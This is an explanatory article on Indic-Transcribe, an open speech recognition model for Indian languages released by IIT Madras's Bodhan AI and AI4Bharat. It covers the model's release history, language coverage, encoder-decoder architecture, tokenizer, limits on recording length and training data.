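# Indic-Transcribe: IIT Madras's speech recognition model for Indian languages

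## What was released, by whom and when

Indic-Transcribe is a speech recognition model for Indian languages that turns a recording of one person speaking into a written transcript. Two groups at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, built it. In early September 2026 they published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who accepts the licence can download and run it. There are two versions, each with 1.2 billion of these numbers, or parameters. Core is more accurate and writes every language in its native script, such as Devanagari for Hindi. Flex offers three output styles and covers two more languages than Core.

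Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into written text, and is used for phone dictation and video captions. Engineers train a neural network on many hours of audio paired with transcripts. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its output comes close to those transcripts. Sound alone is rarely enough to identify what someone said, because speakers run words together, pronounce the same word differently and talk over traffic. A good system must also use context to choose words that fit the audio and form a plausible sentence. Systems usually do best on speech that resembles their training examples, which is a problem for Indian languages.

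### Why Indian speech is hard to transcribe

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists 22 languages, known as the "scheduled languages", which are written in a dozen scripts. Eight of them, including Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, use Devanagari. Tamil, Telugu, Odia and several others each have their own script. A few languages are written in more than one. Kashmiri and Sindhi appear in Perso-Arabic script or Devanagari, and Manipuri in Bengali script or Meetei Mayek, so a system that recognizes every word correctly must still choose which script to use. The scheduled languages are only a small fraction of those spoken in India. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), the paper on another open model for Indian languages, puts the total at more than 700 languages and thousands of dialects. That model has unusually wide coverage, with 65 languages.

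Speech within one language varies from district to district. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by testing 14 ASR systems, not including Indic-Transcribe, on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation from 36,691 speakers of 15 languages. It reports the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Its district map shows the average for four systems that support all 15 languages. The rate ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Most districts in the Hindi-speaking northern states were below 10%.

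Some of that spread comes from differences between languages and has little to do with accent. The systems do badly in North Bihar because many people there speak Maithili or Bhojpuri, and the systems are weaker in both. But Bhogale and colleagues also found that the systems struggled with speakers who had moved away from their home region. The better systems got 55% to 65% of words wrong for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, though this figure may be unreliable because the collection has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers, and only a small share of them can have been recorded in Tamil Nadu.

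Code-mixing, the use of words from two languages in one sentence, is another difficulty. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026), a post by the company that collected those telephone recordings, gives the example of the English word "doctor", which turns up in Hindi conversation and which the same people may write in Devanagari on one occasion and in Latin letters on another. Numbers also have several spoken forms, depending on how formal the speaker is being. The system has to recognise an English word with a Hindi pronunciation inside Hindi grammar, then pick a spelling where no agreed one exists. If the reference transcript uses the other spelling, a naive scorer counts an error even though the system identified the word. The same happens within a single script, where writers often have several acceptable spellings for one borrowed word.

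*Vividh-ASR*, a test set that sorts Indian-language audio by acoustic difficulty, showed that even models with 1.5 billion parameters and thousands of hours of Hindi training data did much worse on real-world speech than on studio recordings. More data of the same kind did not close the gap. On the telephone recordings, Bhogale and colleagues measured an error rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro of about 13% on the quarter of the audio with the best sound quality and 23% on the quarter with the worst.

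### The makers

Mitesh Khapra, a professor at IIT Madras's Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, is principal investigator of both groups behind the model. The older group, AI4Bharat, is a research lab that aims to bring AI for Indian languages level with AI for English by openly releasing datasets, models and applications, according to the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem*, on a talk Khapra gave there in September 2024. IIT Madras' *AI4Bharat* lists the speech datasets Shrutilipi and Kathbath and the speech model IndicWav2Vec among the lab's main contributions. The government's Bhashini programme funded a later project, IndicVoices, which sent collectors across 145 districts. AI4Bharat counts 7,348 hours of spontaneous speech from 16,237 people in all 22 scheduled languages. Before Indic-Transcribe, the lab had also built Indic Conformer,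 an open speech recogniser that was among the 14 systems in the telephone study.

AI4Bharat helps test speech recognition systems as well as build them. Khapra is an author of the Voice of India study, and Bodhan AI lists the study's first author, Kaushal Bhogale, as a team member on Hugging Face, a website for sharing model files. The scores the developers publish for Indic-Transcribe come from the study's benchmark, so people close to the model helped create the test used to evaluate it. On 4 August 2026, two weeks before the first report of Indic-Transcribe, Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) covered the launch by AI4Bharat and Josh Talks of a broader evaluation platform, also called Voice of India.

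Bodhan AI is the Centre of Excellence in AI for Education that India's Ministry of Education set up at IIT Madras. The education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, launched it on 12 February 2026 at a conference in New Delhi. The Ministry of Education's *Bharat Bodhan AI Conclave 2026 kicks off at Bharat Mandapam* (2026) describes the larger plan as a "Bharat EduAI Stack", a shared and open set of components from which schools, companies and state governments could build learning software. Speech recognition is one such component. According to The Week, it could let a student talk to an AI tutor in the language they speak at home instead of typing in English.

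Sarvam AI, an Indian AI company, had some part in that February launch, but the extent of its role is unclear. In the news-agency story in Asianet Newsable (2026), Bodhan AI announces its vision "with Sarvam AI", and the summary above the story names IIT Madras and Sarvam as the project's founders. The ministry gives less detail, reporting that Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, spoke at the gathering about the future of AI in education. In September, The Week named AI4Bharat and the chip company NVIDIA as the partners and did not mention Sarvam.

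The connection matters because Sarvam AI sells a competing speech-to-text service for the 22 scheduled languages and English. Its current model, Saaras V3, falls between Core and Flex in the results that Bodhan AI published. Bodhan AI's *IndicOCR* also acknowledges that the document-reading model released with Indic-Transcribe splits text into units with a tokenizer that Sarvam made for one of its own language models.

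### From the August announcement to the September release

The first public report, Business Today's *From Hindi to regional accents* (2026), appeared on 18 August 2026 and described Khapra introducing a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 26 Indian languages and English. The formal launch came on 4 September, when Business Standard's *Bodhan AI releases open-weight Indian-language AI models for education* (2026) reported that Bodhan AI had launched four models together in partnership with AI4Bharat. Developers could download the weights or use a hosted service. Bodhan AI dates the Hugging Face collection 5 September.

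A second announcement followed on Friday 11 September, this time with NVIDIA as the headline partner. It covered the same four models, so the press reports could easily be mistaken for coverage of two releases. Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026) repeats the earlier reports' statement that Bodhan AI further trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 ASR. Both model cards, the documentation pages that accompany the weights, instead name NVIDIA's Canary 1B v2 as the base model.

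The three companion models do jobs that sit next to transcription:

- **Indic-Translate** translates between English and the 22 scheduled languages, in both directions. According to Sankrityayan (2026), in *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*, it is a version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B that the developers tuned for translating whole documents. Going from one Indian language to another still means passing through English.
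- **Indic-Speak** works in the opposite direction from Indic-Transcribe and reads text aloud. It has 45 voices and about 3.4 billion parameters, and it accepts sentences that mix native and Latin script.
- **IndicOCR** turns an image of a page into text. It reads print in English and all 22 scheduled languages, but handwriting in only 12 of the 22, plus English.

The four programs are separate, but a developer can chain them. In Sankrityayan's classroom example, IndicOCR extracts the text of a scanned lesson, Indic-Translate translates it and Indic-Speak reads the translation aloud, while Indic-Transcribe makes notes from the teacher's spoken explanation.

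A third version of Indic-Transcribe may have been planned. Another Hugging Face account hosts what looks like an early draft of the Flex card, spark-ux's *Indic-Transcribe-flex*, with the author's name still marked "TODO". The draft also calls Flex "pro" and describes a faster version for live speech, called "lite" in some places and "realtime" in another. It lists a delay of 35 milliseconds for the faster version and 150 for Flex, on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The September collection contains no such model, but Bodhan AI's published *Indic-Transcribe-flex* still directs users who need real-time transcription to Indic-Transcribe-lite.

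### Twenty-five, 26 or 27 languages

Press reports and model cards give three different totals for the languages Indic-Transcribe covers. All three are defensible, since the answer depends on the version and on whether English counts as an Indian language. The full list, with the number of languages each version supports in each group, is this:

| Group | Languages | Core | Flex |
|---|---|---|---|
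| Scheduled languages | In Devanagari: Bodo, Dogri, Hindi, Konkani, Maithili, Marathi, Nepali, Sanskrit. In another script: Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia, Punjabi, Santali, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu. In more than one script: Kashmiri, Manipuri, Sindhi | 22 | 22 |
| English | English with Indian accents | 1 | 1 |
| Hindi dialects | Bhojpuri in both versions; Chhattisgarhi and Haryanvi in Flex only | 1 | 3 |
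| Low-resource (little recorded speech to train on) | Bhili | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 25 | 27 |

Khapra's "26 Indian languages and English" therefore refers to Flex, as does the "27 Indian languages" in Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages*, which counts English as an Indian language. The developers do the same on both cards. This is reasonable for a model aimed at English as Indians speak it, but without English, Core covers 24 Indian languages and Flex covers 26.

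The language counts for the companion models do not consistently include English. Vishnukumar (2026), in *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI, AI4Bharat launches four open models for Indian languages*, gives 23 languages for document reading, counting the 22 scheduled languages and English, but 22 for translation, although that model also handles English.

It is unclear whether Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core* supports Chhattisgarhi. The model card leaves Chhattisgarhi out of its language list, but its results table includes a Chhattisgarhi score for Core that is identical to the score for Flex. The card gives no explanation. When a system has no label for a dialect, Bhogale and colleagues' benchmark procedure is to try steering it with a written prompt first and otherwise run it as Hindi, because the 2011 census groups these dialects under Hindi. Core may therefore have transcribed Chhattisgarhi speech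 under the Hindi label and done as well as Flex, which has a Chhattisgarhi label. Someone may also have copied the number across by mistake.

The grouping of Bhojpuri also varies. In the Flex card's overview, Bodhan AI lists it with Bhili among the "extremely low-resource" languages, but the table of language codes further down lists it as a Hindi dialect, as does the Core card. The total is the same either way. The label is a poor guide to how close Bhojpuri is to Hindi in sound or grammar. Official status is no better a guide, since Maithili, its neighbour in north Bihar, is a scheduled language and Bhojpuri is not.

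Being on the list also doesn't guarantee that a language is transcribed well. Bodhan AI warns that Bhili in particular has very little training data. The benchmark table on the cards covers 15 of Flex's 27 languages. The 12 without a score there are English, Haryanvi, Bhili and nine of the scheduled languages (Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Manipuri, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi).

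## How the model turns sound into text

Core and Flex share one design. An encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a decoder uses them to write the transcript one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single letter. Bodhan AI lists 811 million parameters for the encoder and 419 million for the decoder in both versions, so Core's better accuracy must come from training rather than size.

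*Indic-Transcribe Flex — CoreML* (sookie90, 2026), an unofficial conversion of Flex that runs on Apple computers, gives the size of every input and output. These are some of the most exact figures on how data moves through the model.

### From sound wave to spectrogram

A digital recording stores the air pressure at the microphone as a series of measurements. Indic-Transcribe works with 16,000 measurements per second on a single channel (16 kHz mono), and its software converts files recorded at other rates. A 30-second clip is therefore a list of 480,000 numbers.

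Those numbers are hard to use directly, because the same vowel gives different readings each time someone says it. The software first converts them into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Every 10 milliseconds it takes a short slice of audio and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands, which are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Each slice becomes one column of the grid, called a frame. Thirty seconds of audio gives 3,000 frames, plus one extra at the edge in the Apple version. A vowel shows up as a few strong horizontal stripes, and an "s" as a smear near the top. The software then puts loud and quiet recordings on the same scale.

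### The encoder

The encoder is a FastConformer, a design that Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues introduced at NVIDIA in *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (2023). It needs less computation than the Conformer, the earlier speech encoder it is based on. The FastConformer first shortens the sequence with three convolutional layers, which slide a small filter along the sequence and compute each output from a few neighbouring inputs. Each layer halves the number of steps, from 3,000 to 1,500, then 750, then 375.

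Each of the 375 remaining vectors contains 1,024 numbers and represents 80 milliseconds of sound, less than a typical syllable. The encoder has kept the total amount of data the same, since the earlier 3,000 columns of 128 numbers and the 375 vectors of 1,024 both come to 384,000.

The 375 vectors then go through 32 layers, each of which adjusts them using the rest of the clip. Part of this work is self-attention, which lets every vector take in information from every other. From each vector the layer computes a "query", a "key" and a "value". It compares the query of vector *i* with the key of vector *j* by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, written *q·k*. A high total means that *j* is relevant to *i*. The layer turns these totals into weights that add up to 1:

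weight of *j* for *i* = exp(*qᵢ·kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ·kₘ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in the query, and the sum runs over all 375 vectors. FastConformer also adds a term for the distance between the two vectors. The layer then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to vector *i*. Eight "heads" do this in parallel, each with 128 numbers, and each can learn to detect a different kind of relationship. The vector for an unclear vowel can therefore include information from a clearer vowel that the same speaker produced ten seconds earlier.

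Each layer also has a convolution that captures local detail, such as how a consonant runs into the next vowel. Its filter, or kernel, spans nine vectors, or 720 milliseconds of speech. The layer's feed-forward networks process each vector separately.

The model shortens the sequence early because self-attention compares every vector with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. For a 30-second clip, 3,000 frames would require 9 million comparisons per head in each layer. The original Conformer shortens the sequence only fourfold, to 750 vectors, which require 562,500 comparisons. With 375 vectors, there are 140,625 comparisons, a quarter as many as in the Conformer and one sixty-fourth as many as with raw frames.

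The encoder as a whole doesn't become four times cheaper, because the cost of the other parts grows only in proportion to length. Rekesh and colleagues made their changes to a Conformer one at a time and measured the effect of each on a test set of English audiobooks:

| Encoder, with changes added in turn | Word error rate | 20-second clips per second | Billion multiplications with addition |
|---|---|---|---|
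| Original Conformer | 5.19% | 169 | 143.2 |
| Eightfold shortening | 5.11% | 303 | 92.5 |
| Simpler convolutions in the shortening stage | 5.12% | 344 | 53.2 |
| 256 channels there instead of 512 | 5.09% | 397 | 48.8 |
| Kernel of 9 instead of 31 | 4.99% | 467 | 48.7 |

The final encoder was 2.8 times as fast as the original and made slightly fewer errors. The smaller kernel barely changed the amount of arithmetic but made the encoder much faster, so the number of operations only roughly predicts running time. These tests used an encoder of about 110 million parameters, far smaller than the one in Indic-Transcribe, but Rekesh and colleagues also scaled the design up to 1.1 billion parameters without changing its basic structure.

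### The decoder

The decoder starts from a prompt of ten special tokens, which set the language and, in Flex, the script style. It then adds one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end. At each step it passes the text so far through 24 layers, scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which it uses to choose the next token.

The decoder applies self-attention to the tokens it has already written, so that the next word fits the sentence. It also needs information about their order. Canary models encode this by adding a fixed pattern of sine waves for each position in the text, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

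Cross-attention connects the text to the sound. It uses the same arithmetic as self-attention, but the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's vectors. When the decoder is about to write the Hindi word for "five", the largest weights should fall on the part of the clip where the speaker says it. But Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* that the weights can jump back and forth in time, which makes them an unreliable guide to when each word was spoken. NVIDIA uses a separate alignment model to get timestamps for Canary. Indic-Transcribe returns only text and an optional language label, so anyone making video captions would need a similar model.

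The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If *x* is the audio and the transcript has tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, then, with the prompt fixed:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y₁* | *x*) × P(*y₂* | *y₁*, *x*) × … × P(*yₙ* | *y₁*, …, *yₙ₋₁*, *x*)

One of Bodhan AI's sample sentences, which means "I uploaded three files at five o'clock yesterday", contains the words *paanch baje* ("five o'clock"). Suppose the speaker mumbles, and the decoder gives *paas* ("near") a probability of 0.55 and *paanch* ("five") 0.45. Suppose also that *baje* has a probability of 0.9 after *paanch* but 0.05 after *paas*. With these invented numbers, *paanch baje* gets a probability of 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41, and *paas baje* gets less than 0.03, so context outweighs sound.

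Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, would still write *paas* here because it has to choose before it reaches *baje*. Beam search avoids some of these mistakes by keeping several partial transcripts and comparing their total scores, but it requires more computation. In practice the problem is smaller than the example suggests, because the encoder has already processed the whole clip and the sound of *baje* can influence the first choice.

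Writing token by token is slow. The encoder processes a clip once, but all 24 decoder layers have to run again for every token, and saving intermediate results from earlier steps removes only part of the work. This limits how much a faster encoder can speed up the whole system. When Rekesh and colleagues attached a Transformer decoder to their fast encoder, the system ran 1.66 times as fast as with a Conformer encoder on a translation task, but only about 10% faster on a task of extracting commands from speech.

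spark-ux's draft of the Core card has speed figures that the published card leaves out. On one NVIDIA H100 chip, Core processed 3,000 clips in batches at 911 times real time, or about four seconds for an hour of audio. A clip sent on its own took 286 milliseconds at the median. The clips averaged under four seconds, so a single request ran at roughly 13 times real time, and most of the headline speed came from handling many clips together. Someone transcribing an archive can expect something like the higher figure, but an app with one user can't.

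The downloaded weights are 4.6 GB, or four bytes (32 bits) per parameter. Bodhan AI lists Flex as 16-bit, which would halve the file size. The Apple conversion's developer describes the original file as 32-bit, so the 16-bit label probably refers to how the model runs. That conversion cut peak memory on a Mac from more than 7 GB to just under 1 GB, and a version compressed further transcribed a clip in about a quarter of the clip's length.

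### The vocabulary

At each step the decoder chooses from a fixed list of 7,152 tokens. The list has 1,152 special tokens, which carry instructions such as the language label, and 6,000 pieces of text. The same 6,000 pieces are used for English and all the supported Indian languages, which are written in about a dozen scripts.

Bodhan AI made its token list with byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large collection of text, and merges them into a new piece. It repeats this until the list is full. In English, "t" and "h" would merge early, and "th" and "e" soon after. Common words become single tokens and rare words become several, so a typical sentence takes far fewer decoder steps than it has letters.

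BPE depends heavily on the text it starts from. If most of that text is Hindi, Hindi gets long pieces and Santali gets little more than its alphabet. Sekoyan and colleagues avoided this for Canary by using roughly equal amounts of text for each language other than English. They also found that one shared list of pieces did much better than separate lists joined together. A shared list also makes it easier to switch languages mid-sentence, which matters even more in India than in Europe.

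Canary's developers tested vocabularies of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, found that accuracy improved with size, and chose the largest. Excluding special tokens, Canary has about 15,200 pieces of text, two and a half times as many as Indic-Transcribe, although European languages use fewer scripts. A larger vocabulary might therefore help Indic-Transcribe, but no published comparison has tested this on Indian languages.

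Bodhan AI disabled byte fallback, a feature of some tokenizers that lets a decoder write any character. Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and a Devanagari letter normally takes three of them. Byte fallback adds 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, so the decoder can spell out a character byte by byte. Without these tokens, Indic-Transcribe can't write a character that is missing from its 6,000 pieces. Training transcripts that contain such a character would have an "unknown" marker in its place, and in use the model would leave a gap or write something else.

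Leaving out byte fallback probably makes little difference for everyday speech. Most Indian scripts have fewer than a hundred characters in regular use, so the vocabulary has room for all of them and several thousand longer pieces. Rare signs, such as the accent marks in Vedic Sanskrit, are more likely to be missing. A developer adapting the model to a language with a different script would first have to extend the vocabulary. The benefit of leaving out byte fallback is that the decoder can't produce an incomplete group of bytes, which would appear on screen as a garbled character.

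### What came from Canary

Both versions are built on Canary-1b-v2, which NVIDIA released in August 2025 to transcribe 25 European languages and translate between them and English. According to NVIDIA's *Canary-1b-v2* (2025), the model has 978 million parameters, 32 encoder layers and 8 decoder layers.

Indic-Transcribe keeps the 32-layer FastConformer encoder and still steers the decoder with special tokens. It probably also started from Canary's trained encoder weights, since Sankrityayan's summary of the developers' release post calls the encoder "Canary-derived" and the decoder "newly trained". Reusing the encoder but training a new decoder makes sense, because much of what an encoder learns about speech carries over from one language to another, while a decoder trained on European text hasn't been trained to write Tamil or Odia. The new vocabulary would have required some new decoder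 parameters anyway, because the decoder's first and last stages have a separate set for each token.

The new decoder is also much bigger, with 419 million parameters. Canary's has about 167 million, if its encoder has the same 811 million parameters as Indic-Transcribe's. Tripling the number of layers gives the decoder more capacity to learn spelling and grammar in over 20 languages, but makes every token slower to produce. NVIDIA has used a decoder this deep before, in the first Canary model, which has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers according to NVIDIA's catalogue.

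Sekoyan and colleagues also give some reason to keep the FastConformer, which they compared with an encoder based on nGPT, a newer general-purpose design. The newer encoder worked well with huge amounts of data, but FastConformer did better after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected data. Indic-Transcribe was also made by further training an existing model, though the change from European to Indian languages is much larger than any change in that experiment.

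### The mention of Nemotron

The launch publicity names Nemotron 3.5 ASR, not Canary, as the model that Bodhan AI post-trained (trained further). The agency story in Free Press Journal lists Indic-Transcribe as the speech recognition model and mentions the work on Nemotron in the next paragraph, so a reader would naturally assume that Indic-Transcribe is the post-trained Nemotron.

The published weights rule that out. The Apple conversion works directly from Flex's files and has a 32-layer encoder, a 24-layer Transformer decoder and 7,152 possible tokens, exactly as on the model card. Nemotron 3.5 ASR has a different structure, as listed in *Nemotron-3.5 Hinglish Fine-Tuned*, the card for another developer's adaptation of it:

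| | Canary-1b-v2 | Indic-Transcribe | Nemotron 3.5 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | FastConformer, 32 layers | FastConformer, 32 layers | FastConformer, 24 layers |
| Decoder | Transformer, 8 layers | Transformer, 24 layers | RNN-T with a 2-layer recurrent network |
| Parameters | 978 million | 1.23 billion | 638 million |
| Vocabulary | 16,384 | 7,152 | 13,087 |

An RNN-T decoder moves through the encoder's vectors in order. At each one it either outputs a token or moves on to the next, which suits live speech because it never needs to return to an earlier one. Further training adjusts a model's parameters but doesn't add layers or change the type of decoder.

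Bodhan AI probably adapted Nemotron for a separate, unreleased model. Careers360 wrote that Bodhan AI "has also post-trained" Nemotron 3.5 ASR, which may refer to a second speech model. Nemotron 3.5 ASR is built for live transcription, and spark-ux's draft of the Flex card compares Flex with the planned real-time version. That version covers 27 languages, writes only native script and can't identify the language by itself. The draft doesn't name the model that version is built on, so its link to Nemotron is a guess.

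The publicity may also be imprecise. The Week's *New multi lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education* (2026) reported that Bodhan AI had trained and optimised all four models with "NVIDIA Nemotron open models" and NVIDIA's software libraries. But Sankrityayan traces the three companion models to Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The model cards are the better source for Core and Flex.

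### Recordings longer than 30 seconds

Indic-Transcribe handles up to 30 seconds of audio at a time, and Bodhan AI's hosted service accepts no more than that per request. Anyone who runs the downloaded model has to enforce the limit themselves. The developer of the Apple conversion found that Bodhan AI's code doesn't divide long files and that quality falls sharply beyond about 45 seconds. The model cards list the sample rate, number of channels and file formats but not a maximum length, so a user could easily submit a whole lecture without realizing that its length is why the transcript is poor.

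The 30-second limit comes from training, where no clip was longer. Memory would allow much longer audio. Rekesh and colleagues could process 25 minutes at once on a single NVIDIA A100 chip, and more than 11 hours after they restricted each vector's attention to its neighbours. Their encoder may have been smaller than Indic-Transcribe's, but 25 minutes is 50 times the current limit. Raising the limit would mainly require training on longer clips.

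An hour-long lecture therefore needs at least 120 chunks. The simplest approach is to cut every 30 seconds, but this can split a word and leave both halves unrecognisable. Cutting at pauses is safer, and a small program that detects speech can find them. Another option is to let neighbouring chunks overlap by a few seconds and merge the transcripts where their words match, but this can fail when the model transcribes the overlap differently in each chunk.

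Chunking greatly reduces the computation needed for attention. An hour of audio gives 45,000 encoder vectors, and comparing every vector with every other would take about 2 billion comparisons per head in each layer. Splitting the hour into 120 chunks reduces that to 17 million. But the model processes each chunk without the context of the others, so it can't use a clear pronunciation of a name in the first minute to recognize a mumbled one in the tenth, and it may spell the name differently each time.

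Rekesh and colleagues measured something close to this loss on English recordings. With audio in 20-second pieces, their model had a word error rate of 9.15% on TED talks and 17.65% on company earnings calls. A version that processed each recording whole, with attention limited to about 10 seconds on either side plus one shared vector for the entire recording, had error rates of 7.5% and 11.85%. That version also had some extra training, so the added context may not account for the full difference. Still, the one-third drop in the error rate on earnings calls suggests that a 30-second model loses a fair amount of accuracy on long recordings.

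### Several speakers and difficult sound

Bodhan AI trained the model on recordings of one person at a time. The model doesn't label speakers, so a transcribed conversation reads as if one person were talking. The cards recommend a separate diarization program, which works out who spoke when. Such a program typically finds the stretches that contain speech, computes a numerical "voiceprint" for each short piece and groups the pieces that sound alike. The user then cuts the recording wherever the speaker changes, splits any turn longer than 30 seconds and transcribes each piece separately.

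This adds its own errors. A cut that comes slightly late attributes the first word of an answer to the person who asked the question, and a "yes" or "haan" may be too short for a reliable voiceprint. Very short turns also leave the transcription model with almost no context.

Diarization doesn't solve overlapping speech. When two people talk at once, their voices add together in the spectrogram, and the decoder can write only one sequence of words, so it may follow the louder speaker or mix the two. Splitting the sound into one track per person is a harder task called source separation. According to Sankrityayan, the developers list both diarization and separating overlapping speakers as future work.

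Some telephone systems avoid this difficulty by recording each caller on a separate channel. It is better to transcribe these channels one at a time, because the conversion command on the model cards merges all channels, which would mix the callers' voices.

In the cards, Bodhan AI advertises reliable results in crowded markets and on call-centre floors, but it says under Flex's limitations that quality drops with heavily overlapping speech, distant microphones and very noisy recordings. A distant microphone picks up echoes from the walls along with the direct sound, so each 80-millisecond vector contains traces of earlier syllables. Noise can hide consonants such as "s" and "f", which carry little energy. Bodhan AI gives no error rates for different levels of noise or distance, so users can't tell from the cards at what point transcripts get worse.

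The published Core card leaves out this warning, although spark-ux's draft included it. Core has the same encoder design as Flex, and nothing suggests that it avoids the problem.

Recordings with no speech are a related risk, because this kind of decoder can produce fluent text for silence or background noise. Sekoyan and colleagues tried to prevent this in Canary by adding 36,000 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts to its training data. Indic-Transcribe's decoder is new, so it would have to learn again to output nothing for such audio. Removing long silences before transcription is a simple precaution.

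### Live transcription

Neither published version can transcribe speech as it happens. Every vector in the encoder depends on the whole clip, including later sound, so processing can't start until the clip ends. An app could send a new clip every second or two, but it would keep repeating the same work, and words already on the screen might change.

Nemotron 3.5 ASR, by contrast, is designed for streaming. In the configuration that *Nemotron-3.5 Hinglish Fine-Tuned* describes, the model can use 56 earlier vectors, about four and a half seconds of speech, and only three later ones when it processes each vector. It therefore works in steps of 320 milliseconds. According to DeepInfra's *Nemotron 3.5 ASR Streaming Multilingual 0.6b*, it also stores its results for earlier audio and processes only the new part. Restricting the range of vectors leaves less context for each word, which is one reason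 developers often offer separate models for live and recorded speech.

Bodhan AI appears not to have released the "lite" version, or any other streaming model, since September. Developers who need live transcription in Indian languages can use other models, such as ARTPARK-IISc's *SraVaani-0.5-live*, which covers 63 Indian languages and dialects. It also uses a FastConformer encoder, which stores its earlier results as Nemotron's does.

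## What the model was trained on

Bodhan AI trained Indic-Transcribe on 1.3 million hours (about 148 years) of audio, according to Sankrityayan's summary of the release post. The developers combined recordings transcribed by people, synthetic speech from text-to-speech programs, and recordings whose transcripts were collected or generated by software (weak supervision).

Sankrityayan doesn't give the proportions of these, the hours per language or the order of training stages, and gives only one total, so it is unclear whether Core and Flex used the same data. Bodhan AI's model cards have no section on training data and list no datasets. In them, Bodhan AI advertises a deep vocabulary in education, agriculture and healthcare but doesn't identify the recordings it came from. The Week reported that NVIDIA and Bodhan AI are working together on datasets and training recipes for future models.

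The draft of Bodhan AI's Core card on the spark-ux account lists Kashmiri, Maithili, Sanskrit, Bodo and Bhili as having the least training data and the highest error rates. The published card omits this warning. Maithili is the only one of the five in the draft's results table, where the model does slightly better on it than on Malayalam and clearly better than on Bhojpuri, so the amount of training data can't fully explain the differences in error rates.

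Training sets of more than a million hours are no longer unusual. Business Standard reports that Sarvam AI trained Saaras V3 on more than one million hours of audio. In Business Today's *Gnani AI launches Prisma v2.5* (2026), the Indian company Gnani AI says it trained its model on 14 million hours in only 12 languages. These totals are hard to compare because one developer may count synthetic speech or near-duplicate recordings that another leaves out.

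### Automatic transcripts

Transcribing this much audio by hand would be impractical. If an hour of audio took five hours to transcribe, 1.3 million hours would take more than 3,000 people a year. Weak supervision allows much more training data, but some of it contains errors. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper this way on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the web in 96 languages, according to Weights & Biases' *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Low-Resource Dravidian Languages*.

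Sometimes a rough transcript already exists, such as a caption file or a newsreader's script. Software then has to work out which words belong to which seconds of audio, a step called forced alignment. An existing speech model estimates the probability of each character in each short slice of sound. The aligner lays the known text along the recording, keeping the characters in order, and looks for the placement with the highest total score:

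score = Σₜ log p(*cₜ* | audio at *t*)

Here *cₜ* is the character that the aligner assigns to slice *t*. Alignment is much easier than recognizing speech from scratch, because only the timing of the words is unknown. A stretch with a low score probably has the wrong text, perhaps because the speaker departed from the script. The software can drop that stretch and cut the rest into short clips.

AI4Bharat built Shrutilipi from existing text in this way. AIKosh, the Indian government's portal for AI datasets, describes it as more than 6,400 hours of All India Radio news bulletins in 12 languages, which AI4Bharat mined and aligned with their text. News bulletins suit the method because presenters mostly read from a script, but for the same reason they contain little of the hesitation and unfinished phrasing of ordinary speech.

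Most audio has no transcript. Developers can use an existing model to transcribe it, a method called pseudo-labelling. They train a first model on the human transcripts they have, run it on the untranscribed audio, discard doubtful results and train a new model on the larger collection. They can then repeat the process, using the new model to transcribe the audio.

Filtering can be crude. NVIDIA's *Speech AI Expands Global Reach With Telugu Language Breakthrough* describes how the company's team prepared data for a Telugu speech recognition competition. The team cut the audio into clips of under 20 seconds, discarded those shorter than one second, and removed any sentence with more than 30 characters per second of audio. A ten-second clip with a 400-character transcript would fail that last test, at 40 characters per second. Hardly anyone talks that fast, so the text probably belongs to a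 longer stretch of audio.

The main danger is that the new model learns the old one's mistakes. Training minimizes −log P(*y* | *x*), where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the new model gives to the supplied transcript *y* for audio *x*. Over many similar clips, the average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each transcript appears. Suppose that for one regional pronunciation of *paanch* ("five"), the old model writes *paas* ("near") in 60% of clips and *paanch* in 40%. If nothing else in the clips separates the two cases, the new model learns to give *paas* a probability of 0.6. It then always outputs the more probable word, so its error rate on these clips is 100%, compared with 60% for the old model.

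Scattered mistakes do much less harm. If the labeller's wrong answers were spread over 12 different words at 5% each, *paanch* would still be the most common answer at 40%, and the new model would always get it right. This is how a model can be more accurate than the one that labelled its data.

Limiting characters per second filters out some fast speakers, and keeping only high-confidence transcripts favours speech that the labeller already handled well. That second filter is most likely to remove speech with strong accents or street noise.

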